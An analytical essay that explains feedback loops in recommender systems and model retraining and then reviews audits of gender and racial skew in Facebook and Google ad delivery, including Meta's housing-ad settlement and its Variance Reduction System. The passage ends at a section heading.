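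This correction works only as well as the calls reflect actual crime, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. They also propose discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90% of the crimes its officers find there and 10% of those they find in B. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. A video app could similarly give a click less weight the more often it had shown the video.

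In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt looked for a similar effect among 100 simulated users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item per round, and an item had less appeal the lower it was in the list. An item in second place had 57% of the appeal it would have had in first. This seems realistic, given that Google's top result kept 56% of its clicks when it moved down one place, although appeal and clicks are measured on different scales.

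In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew each user's tastes. When they trained a recommender only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender for a while, and then the excess disappeared. When they retrained it every round, the excess kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. Users whose choices had become most like someone else's generally benefited least from the recommendations. The excess grew even though the simulation added new items every round and mixed them into each user's list. In a preliminary trial, weighting the recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence reduced the effect and gave users more of what they liked.

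*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests change in response to recommendations. Clicking an item typically raises the user's interest in it, and seeing it without clicking lowers that interest. Under fairly mild conditions, interest in any item the system keeps showing drifts arbitrarily far from where it began. In simulations that showed five items at a time, a recommender with exact knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them by trying items whose appeal was uncertain. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift but did not stop it.

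Exploration usually slows this drift, but it can also speed it up by finding the items whose appeal grows fastest. The only sure way Jiang and colleagues found to prevent the drift is to limit how often the user sees each item, which requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. Their result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing draws people back towards their earlier tastes. In the model, interest would become extreme even if the system showed a single item forever, and the recommender affects only how fast this happens and for which items.

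A loop can also form when one model's outputs become training data for the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies how this can amplify a dataset's biases. Suppose 60% of the cooks in a collection of photographs are women, and a model that cannot tell a cook's gender from the picture labels every cook a woman because that is the more likely answer. If the model supplies half the labels in each new dataset and people supply the rest, the share of cooks labelled as women rises to 80% and stays there. Without any human labels, it would rise to 100%. A model that answered "woman" at random 60% of the time would leave the share unchanged.

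Language models may lose rare material altogether. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, and called this model collapse. For example, an expression that occurs once in a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand. If it were absent, a model that copied the sample's frequencies would never produce it, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues were concerned with a future in which most training data is text from earlier models. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* explains that a collapsed model still works, but its responses drift.

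### Retraining on a stable signal

Moritz Hardt answered this literature in July 2026 with *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, however small that part may be. For watch time, this stable signal could be the quality of the video. If the platform predicts that people will watch video x for f(x) minutes, and gives it prominence accordingly, the average time they actually watch is

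s(x) + βf(x)

where s(x) is the stable signal and β is the strength of the model's influence. A model fitted to unlimited data with squared error predicts this average, so each round of retraining gives

fₜ₊₁(x) = s(x) + βfₜ(x)

The forecast stops changing when f = s + βf, which means f = s/(1 − β). As with the coin, each round multiplies the distance to this fixed point by a constant, here β, so the forecasts converge if β is between 0 and 1. Suppose a click depends 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality, so that β = 0.9 and s = 0.1 × quality. The fixed point is then (0.1 × quality)/(1 − 0.9), which equals quality, so the platform ends up ranking by quality alone. Convergence is slow, because 22 rounds of retraining remove only about nine-tenths of the initial error.

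When β exceeds 1, the forecasts grow without limit. With s = 1 and β = 1.5 they run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and so on. The fixed point is −2, and each round moves the forecast further away from it. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. If m is the average outcome in the current data, retraining now picks the f that minimises

(f − m)² + δf²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The slope of this expression is zero when f = m/(1 + δ), so the update becomes

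fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

and the fixed point is s/(1 + δ − β). Each round now multiplies the distance by β/(1 + δ), so retraining with a positive β converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1. In the example, δ = 1 is enough, and the forecast settles at 2 minutes. People then watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, twice the forecast. The penalty makes the forecasts wrong, but if β is the same for every video, it makes them all wrong by the same factor and the order still follows the stable signal.

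An operator that needs only the order can instead rescale all the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled forecasts converge to the stable signal from almost any starting point, for any positive β shared by all items. An operator could also calculate the signal without waiting for convergence, if β and s stay the same between rounds. In the sequence 0, 1, 2.5, the second change is 1.5 times the first, so β = 1.5 and s = 1.

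Hardt treats language models in the same way, with human text as the stable signal. If a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's error by λ. With 10% fresh text, about 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. The error still tends to zero if the share of fresh text shrinks towards zero slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the error never falls below 29% of its starting value. The error shrinks much more slowly if the training data also keeps all the old generated text. If 10% of each round's additions are fresh, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

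This is a good reason to doubt that strong influence alone must lead to runaway loops, but it does not refute all the earlier results. Hardt's theorem assumes some exploration, because it requires every relevant item or context to stay in the data. In the hypothetical video app, the guitar lesson in ninth place gets no views at all. Similarly, when the police department relies on its officer's discoveries, the crime rate affects the records only through patrols, so an area with no patrols contributes nothing. Residents' calls, if accurate, supply the independent part that Hardt's model requires.

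His result for language models also assumes that each model fits unlimited data perfectly. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its predecessor's output would match its predecessor exactly, so the analysis leaves out the way rare expressions disappear when samples are limited. Fresh human text could bring those expressions back, but only if it contains enough of them. In Jiang and colleagues' model, nothing draws interests back towards their starting point, so retraining would follow them to extremes instead of recovering the original tastes.

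### When influence differs between items

Even when Hardt's theorem applies, the final ranking can be wrong. His paper includes a version in which β varies from item to item, so that each forecast settles at s(x)/(1 − β(x)). Suppose item A has a stable signal of 1 and β = 0.8, while item B has a stable signal of 2 and β = 0.5. A might be a clip that people watch mainly when the app puts it in front of them, and B a lesson that people look for. Starting from forecasts of zero, retraining gives:

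| Round | Forecast for A (minutes) | Forecast for B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.97 |
| 8 | 4.16 | 3.98 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 4.00 |

A ends up first although its stable signal is half as strong, because the loop multiplies each signal by 1/(1 − β), which is 5 for A and only 2 for B. This can happen even when retraining converges. People then watch A for five minutes and B for four, exactly as predicted, so the platform would find no error to correct. If it retrained nightly and checked the order after a week, B would still be in front.

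If the platform wants only watch time, there is a fair case for putting A first, because people do watch it for longer. If both items had the prominence that goes with a four-minute forecast, people would watch A for 4.2 minutes and B for 4. But with little or no promotion they would watch B for longer, and if the stable signal measures quality, the ranking puts the worse item first. The example also lets the platform promote both items as much as it likes, whereas a real feed has a limited number of places.

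Regularisation can restore the order. With a penalty of δ, the forecast for A settles at 1/(0.2 + δ) and the forecast for B at 2/(0.5 + δ), so B ranks first whenever δ exceeds 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the forecasts are 1.43 for A and 2 for B. However, the system would look worse on the usual tests, because forecasts that were exact would now be a third too low, and total viewing of the two items would fall from 9 minutes to about 5. The operator would need a reason to value the stable signal for its own sake. The operator could estimate each item's β from successive retraining rounds, as above, but only if the data had little noise and the influence stayed constant.

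### Individual and collective diversity

Recommenders might help each person find a wider range of things while concentrating the whole population on the same few. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this possibility using purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained eight kinds of recommender monthly for two simulated years. They varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%, where the adoption rate is the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

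They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to a few. Individual diversity is how evenly one person's consumption is spread over the items that person has consumed. Collective diversity is how evenly everyone's combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. A low individual coefficient does not necessarily mean that a person has explored much, because someone who buys only two products, ten times each, has a coefficient of 0.

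At the end of the two years, individual diversity on Last.fm was much greater at higher adoption rates. On Amazon the differences were small and varied between recommenders. Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, a recommender that uses the overall pattern of who bought what, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. The changes on Last.fm were milder. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, brought new listeners to less popular artists there.

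However, individual diversity declined throughout the two years at every adoption rate, and higher adoption mainly raised its starting level. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, because the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes. Collective concentration generally increased, but more and more slowly, as if approaching a limit.

The trend in individual diversity is weak evidence against recommenders, though, because the adoption rates included zero, at which nobody followed a recommendation. The simulated users' independent choices also formed a feedback loop, since 40% of the items they considered were currently popular with everyone, 40% came from their own past choices, and only 20% were new to them. Some narrowing would probably have occurred under any recommender, or none. The comparison between adoption rates is better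 evidence of what recommenders do in the simulation, and it shows the clearest harm in collective diversity on Amazon. Field experiments are needed to test whether real people behave like the simulated users.

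## How ad auctions skew who sees an ad

Advertising is one of the easiest parts of a large platform to test with field experiments, because outsiders do not need the company's help. Anyone can buy an ad on Facebook or Google, choose who may see it, and get a report on who it reached. Researchers who did this found that an ad can reach mostly men, or mostly Black users, even when the advertiser chose a balanced audience.

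### From an audience to an impression

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed early experiments, in which the researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. A Facebook advertiser supplies a headline, text, a picture and a link, then chooses an audience, which can be as broad as all adults in the United States or as narrow as an uploaded list of phone numbers. The advertiser also sets a budget and an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. After approving the ad, Facebook chooses which members of that audience see it, a step called ad delivery.

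Each time a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The winning ad is shown to the user once, which is called an impression. The platform's software usually bids for advertisers, and it may spread an advertiser's budget over the day or skip an advertiser whose ad the user has just seen.

An advertiser often wants to pay for a result, such as a click, while the platform has only impressions to give. The platform therefore has to estimate how likely each impression is to produce the result. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, describes an "effective bid" that takes this probability into account. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses to rank the competing ads:

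total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Ad quality is a score for the ad's content. Meta's machine-learning systems control all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

### Two causes of the same skew

Suppose an employer advertises a job to equal numbers of men and women and bids $10 per click. The platform estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. In this example, ad quality is zero and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.15 for every user. The employer's ad has a total value of 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 for a man and 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 for a woman, so only men see it. If the employer bids $16, the values rise to 0.32 and 0.16, and both men and women see it.

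At the lower bid, the ad wins every auction for men and none for women, even though men are predicted to click only twice as often. In real auctions, rivals' values vary, so the ad would win some of the auctions for women and the skew would be milder.

Competition can produce the same result even when predicted relevance is equal. Suppose the platform expects 2% of both sexes to click, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the best rival ad scores 0.15 for a man and 0.25 for a woman. An ad with a $10 bid scores 0.20 for everyone, so it again reaches only men.

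| Cause of the skew | Bid | Ad's value, men | Rival's value, men | Ad's value, women | Rival's value, women | Who sees the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted relevance | $10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Men |
| Predicted relevance | $16 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | Both |
| Competition | $10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Men |
| Competition | $16 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Both |

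The audience of a single ad therefore cannot show which cause was at work, so Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Both ads face the same competition for women from other advertisers, so any difference in who sees them should come from how the platform rates their content.

### Competition for costly users

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) report a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They meant its delivery to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. They argue that younger women cost more to reach because they are a prized audience, so an algorithm that gets the most for the advertiser's money will show the ad to more men than women. A summary by the Lazaridis Institute gives these women's ages as 25 to 34.

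Ali and colleagues point out that women were more likely than men to click on the science-career ads and that Facebook had more female users, so low interest among women does not explain this result. If the platform's estimates were roughly right, the estimated action rate was higher for women, but the higher price of reaching them outweighed it.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of price by running one ad at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad was open to all US users, and −0.73 when it was open only to people on random lists of phone numbers.

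Ali and colleagues conclude that market effects alone can skew delivery. That is probably true, but their budget experiment does not quite prove it. The experiment shows that women cost more to reach with that ad, but not whether this was because rivals bid more for them or because Facebook expected them to be less interested. In the worked example, raising the bid to $16 brings in women in either case.

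Women also cost more to reach in recent campaigns on Google Search. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency advertising a website for small-business owners. In early 2025 they ran separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. In the campaigns that aimed for clicks, men accounted for 49.9% of spending but 52.2% of impressions, which implies that an impression cost about 10% more for women.

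### Pictures that nobody could see

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. One ad linked to a bodybuilding site and the other to a cosmetics site, and both could be shown to adults of either sex. With a blank picture and no words, men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text made little difference. With the pictures added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average, and 91% in one run, while the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% women.

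Swapping the pictures weakened the skew. An ad with bodybuilding text and the cosmetics picture went mainly to women, while one with cosmetics text and the bodybuilding picture reached men and women in nearly equal numbers. In another test, the researchers ran the original ads for six and a half hours before swapping the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

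The speed of this reversal suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically instead of waiting to see who clicked. To check, Ali and colleagues took five pictures that they expected to interest mostly men and five that they expected to interest mostly women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares to users, but the files still contained the image data. The researchers ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank pictures at the same time, with identical text, links and bids.

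When the ads were open to all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones. The transparent copies had almost the same audiences as the originals. In a smaller audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%, a much narrower but still statistically significant gap.

People cannot react differently to white squares that look the same, so the skew must have come from the platform's trained estimate of relevance, which existed before anyone could respond to the ad. Platforms use records of how people responded to earlier ads to decide who sees later ones, so the estimate probably contained associations learned from other people's clicks on other ads. Ali and colleagues could not see how Facebook's classifier had been trained or what the classifier detected in the pictures.

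These ads also had reach as their objective, meaning that the advertiser wanted as many people as possible to see them, and every impression counted as a success whether or not the user clicked. But Facebook's 2019 description of its auction included a judgement of how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad, so predictions about individual users could affect delivery through the quality term as well as the estimated action rate.

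### Ads for jobs and housing

Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people an ad reaches, but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records, which list it. They built an audience from white voters in one group of media markets and Black voters in another. Facebook reports where viewers are, so the researchers could infer a viewer's race from their location. About 10% of impressions went to people outside the chosen areas, whom the researchers could not classify by race.

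They advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and one with no people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The audience that saw the lumber ads was 90% men and 72% white. For supermarket cashier ads it was 85% women, and for taxi ads it was 75% Black. The janitor ads' audience was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Most differences between jobs remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

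The housing ads varied in whether the property was for sale or rent and in how expensive it seemed. The estimated share of white users in the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale, and there was little skew by sex. A generic ad that just linked to Google reached an audience similar to that of the luxury rental ads, so the 27% figure alone doesn't show skew, and only the difference between the housing ads shows that their content mattered.

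The lumber and cashier ads differed in their text, pictures and links, so the experiment cannot show which of these Facebook's system responded to. It also doesn't show how other employers' lumber ads would fare. But the gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and because the ads faced the same competition, competition cannot by itself explain why the lumber ads' audience was 90% men and the cashier ads' was 15%.

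### Jobs with the same qualifications

A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified for, say, lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule this out. They paired real vacancies that required similar qualifications at employers with different proportions of women:

- Delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women.
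- Software engineers at Nvidia, where 19% of all employees were women, and at Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs.
- Sales staff at a car dealer and at a jeweller. Women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at US car dealers and 62% at jewellers.

The researchers used neutral text and pictures of only company logos or offices. They ran each pair three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn, with a different audience each time on a given platform, and chose an objective meant to attract applicants. In all nine Facebook runs, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a significantly higher proportion of women. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a significant difference, and it barely passed the threshold. If LinkedIn's delivery had no skew, nine tests at the 95% level would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant difference.

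The LinkedIn result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a modest skew could have gone unnoticed. Some runs had only a few hundred impressions, and LinkedIn hid 31% to 44% of the locations that the researchers needed to infer viewers' sex.

Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the objective, which asks only for views. The gaps became smaller, but for each kind of job at least two of the three runs still showed a significant difference. An employer that asks for applicants may therefore increase the skew without realising it.

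A small gap between paired ads has another possible explanation. Suppose Facebook predicts that 2% of people will click on the Domino's ad and 3% on the Instacart ad, with no difference between the sexes. At $10 per click, the ads score 0.20 and 0.30. If the best rival ad scores 0.15 for a man and 0.25 for a woman, as in the competition example, the Domino's ad reaches only men and the Instacart ad reaches both sexes. The audiences then differ because the platform predicts that one ad is more popular overall and because women are more expensive to reach.

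This could contribute to the Facebook results but is unlikely to account for all of them, because the ad for the workplace with more women would also have to be the more popular one overall in all three pairs. Price also seems to have a limited effect, since a fifty-fold increase in Ali and colleagues' budget changed the share of men in the audience by only about ten percentage points.

### Ads for colleges

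*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studies education ads, where the concern is that Black users might see too many ads for poor opportunities. Students at for-profit colleges in the United States have historically defaulted on loans more often and earned less than students at other colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges, compared with 14% at public colleges.

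The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and most admitted a large majority of applicants. Each pair of ads ran for 24 hours on Meta with the same budget and an audience that was half Black and half white. The ads used the same wording except for the college's name, and their pictures showed a campus or a logo.

The researchers ran each pair of ads twice, and the second time they switched the areas from which they drew Black and white voters. In all six runs the for-profit college's ad reached a larger proportion of Black users, and in five the difference was significant. The exception came from the pair of colleges whose student bodies differed least in racial makeup.

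The gaps widened when the researchers used the colleges' own ads. They picked ads typical of each college, so the for-profit college's ad showed a Black face and the public college's ad showed a white one. In one pair, the gap grew from 7 percentage points to 11. Part of this increase comes from the colleges' choice of faces.

Three more colleges had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University's ad. The racial difference between audiences was significant for two of the three colleges.

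Familiarity might explain some of this. Black users may know a college better if more of their relatives went there or if it has advertised to them heavily. Imana and colleagues tried to limit such effects by choosing unselective colleges and recruiting their audience from other states, but they could not measure familiarity directly. Even if familiarity explains the whole gap, the ads of a college that now advertises evenly would still follow the pattern of its earlier recruitment.

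### Whether relevance justifies the skew

Facebook says it aims to show people the ads "most pertinent to them", which is a reasonable defence of skewed delivery for many products. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the ad for a general list reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for a country music list and 13% for a hip-hop list. If tastes do differ this way on average, showing the ads evenly would waste advertisers' money and bore more users. Corpus and Koenecke cite research showing that when groups respond at different rates, enforcing equal delivery makes ads less effective even if the platform's predictions are perfect.

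For job ads, the defence could mean that the platform finds qualified people or that it finds interested people. The 2021 audit is strong evidence against the claim about qualifications, since the paired jobs required similar ones and Facebook's delivery still differed. It does not refute the claim about interest. Women might be more likely to click on an Instacart ad than a Domino's ad, perhaps because more of them already use Instacart. The researchers had no way to find out how the women who did not see an ad would have responded to it.

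But a real difference in interest would not justify every amount of skew. In the worked example, even if the estimates of 2% and 1% were accurate, the women who would have clicked would never see the job at a $10 bid. The auction also considers only the action the campaign optimises for, and optimising for another action might reverse the skew. The agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study ran two Google campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024, identical except that one maximised clicks and the other maximised conversions, which the agency defined as a further click on the website's resources. Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign.

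Men clicked on the ads more often, while women were slightly more likely to use the website after clicking. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the skew, but if these differences were responsible, men were favoured only because "relevance" was measured by clicks. The 50% target was based on the state's population, and women may not have made up half of the people searching for business terms. But both campaigns used the same keywords, so this cannot easily explain the difference between them.

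The estimates may also depend on whom earlier ads reached. If women rarely see ads for a kind of job, the platform gets few clicks from them that could correct a low estimate, just as the video app in the first section learned nothing about the guitar lesson it never showed. The audits do not test this directly, because they ran for hours or days and measured the skew in delivery without following what the platform learned from it.

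I would accept relevance as a defence of skewed delivery for album and cosmetics ads, where little is at stake, but not for job ads, because people who aren't shown them lose the chance to apply without knowing it.

The skew in job ads also fits the definition of unspecified behaviour, at least in how it began. It was regular, the results with transparent pictures link it to a trained estimate, and no advertiser asked for it. But by the time of the 2021 audit, Ali and colleagues' results had been public for almost two years, so Facebook could no longer treat the skew as a surprise.

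### What outside auditors cannot see

Auditors who buy ads get the same data as any other advertiser, mainly totals by age, sex or place. They do not see the bids the platform makes for them, the estimated action rates, the quality scores or the rival ads. They can therefore show that a platform treats two ads differently, but not which part of the system is responsible or whether its predictions are accurate. A platform could check the predictions by showing some ads to a random sample of the audience and comparing the responses.

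Audits are also expensive for academic researchers. The 2021 study took months and cost close to $5,000, and an earlier one on political ads cost up to $13,000. Google also labels some users' sex as "unknown", so Corpus and Koenecke had to leave them out of their main measure of skew. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so the omission may not be random.

Some auditors study the ads that users receive instead of buying their own. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, ran 56 automated TikTok accounts in March and April 2026 and recorded about 80,000 videos, 30% of which were ads. In their first study, ads made up 29.4% of videos overall but as much as 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared videos. In their second, the most expensive phone received the fewest ads and the cheapest received the largest discounts. This method covers real campaigns but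 cannot separate the platform's choices from the advertisers'. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so advertisers may have intended the discounts to differ.

Race is especially hard to audit, because only a few states list it in their public voter records. Elsewhere, auditors can infer it from surnames and addresses, but the errors make skew look smaller than it is, because the list for each racial group includes people from the other. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) proves that this always happens for paired ads when there is skew, assuming the platform's skew follows people's true race. It also proves that the errors do not create skew where there is none.

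Mislabelling people's race can have a large effect on an audit of ad delivery. In a test on North Carolina voters, 47% of the people a common inference method labelled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. Suppose an auditor uploads a list of 15,000 people with each label and runs two ads that would normally reach 6.5% of them. Suppose also that the platform shows the first ad to Black users 13% less often than normal and to everyone else 13% more often, but delivers the second evenly.

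With accurate lists, the first ad's audience would be 43.5% Black and the second's 50%, a clearly significant gap of 6.5 percentage points. With the inferred lists, the figures appear to be 47.8% and 50%, and the 2.2-point gap is too small to be significant in a sample of this size. The auditor would wrongly report no evidence of skew. Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates, and in simulations it detected skew that the uncorrected test missed. Meta's Variance Reduction System, its court-agreed remedy for skewed delivery, also relies on inferred race, so the same kind of error could affect it.

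## Legal attempts to correct skewed ad delivery

In August 2018 an official of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint that Facebook's handling of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019, and Facebook chose to have a federal court decide it. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that the two sides then postponed the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated. The Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day.

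The Justice Department objected to three practices. Meta had let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits and had offered a tool that used these traits to find people similar to a group the advertiser selected. Its delivery algorithms also relied partly on these traits to decide who in the chosen audience saw a housing ad. Facebook had already limited the targeting options for housing ads under a 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups, but Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an ad.

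The department alleged that these practices involved both disparate treatment, meaning that Meta had deliberately classified users by protected traits, and disparate impact, meaning that the algorithms affected protected groups differently. Disparate impact does not require intent, so it can cover behaviour that no designer specified.

Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on either claim. It paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Act allowed, and agreed to stop using the similarity tool for housing ads and to build a system to reduce skew in their delivery. The settlement would lapse, and the department could return to court, unless the two sides agreed on targets for the system by December 2022. They did, and Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the system, called the Variance Reduction System, was running for US housing ads.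 Meta later extended it voluntarily to job and credit ads.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Under the settlement, the system weights each person by how many ads they saw in that time. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many ads, the baseline for comparison is one-third men and two-thirds women.

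If e_g is group g's share of this baseline and d_g is its share of the ad's impressions, the ad's variance is

V = ½ Σ |e_g − d_g|

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The system calculates variance separately for sex and for race, with four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

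Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode. It assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The system periodically measures a running ad's variance and adjusts the bids that Meta makes for the advertiser. Imana and colleagues explain that a machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for each user. The model receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user. It does not receive the user's sex or race, but the embedding must carry some information about them, or the model could not determine whose bid to raise.

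In the job ad example from the previous section, a $10 bid won the auctions for men but not for women. Multiplying the bid for a woman by 1.6 would be enough to show her the ad. The system could also multiply the bid for a man by 0.7. This would lower the ad's value from 0.20 to 0.14, just below the best rival's 0.15, so he would no longer see it. Both changes reduce the skew towards men, but only the first shows the ad to anyone new.

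### The targets and Meta's results

The settlement's targets concern coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a given threshold. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the targets and Meta's results for May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
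|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including the lower ones that applied at first. In its first review, Guidehouse found that coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 77.2% for ads with over 1,000 impressions, against a target of 72.2%.

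Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated coverage from totals Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depended on the 50% cutoff for assigning race. The matching figures show that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but they are weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no test ads.

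Errors in estimated race could also make an ad look fairer than it is. If Meta's estimates were as inaccurate as those in the North Carolina example in the previous section, an ad with a true racial variance of 14% could appear to have a variance below 5%.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running each of six ads with and without the housing label, which switches the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, not housing, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. The researchers ran 36 pairs, half to measure skew by race and half by sex.

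Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This is somewhat circular, because it makes those ads look close to the baseline. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, is close to the 43% and 57% among the users Meta matched to the uploaded lists, so the reduction in racial variance is probably real.

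However, ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per 1,000 different people reached. Without the system, the hair product ad tended to go to Black users and women. In four of its six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, whether the comparison was between Black and white users or women and men. The two versions of each ad had separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore explain some of the cost differences, though this effect should partly cancel out over 36 pairs.

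The system had a much weaker effect on ads labelled as job or credit. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black with the housing label, and 55–60% Black with a job or credit label. Meta has no legal targets for job and credit ads. The evidence is limited, since the comparison used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary extension did little to correct the skew that earlier audits had found in job ads.

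### How Meta could meet the targets without widening access

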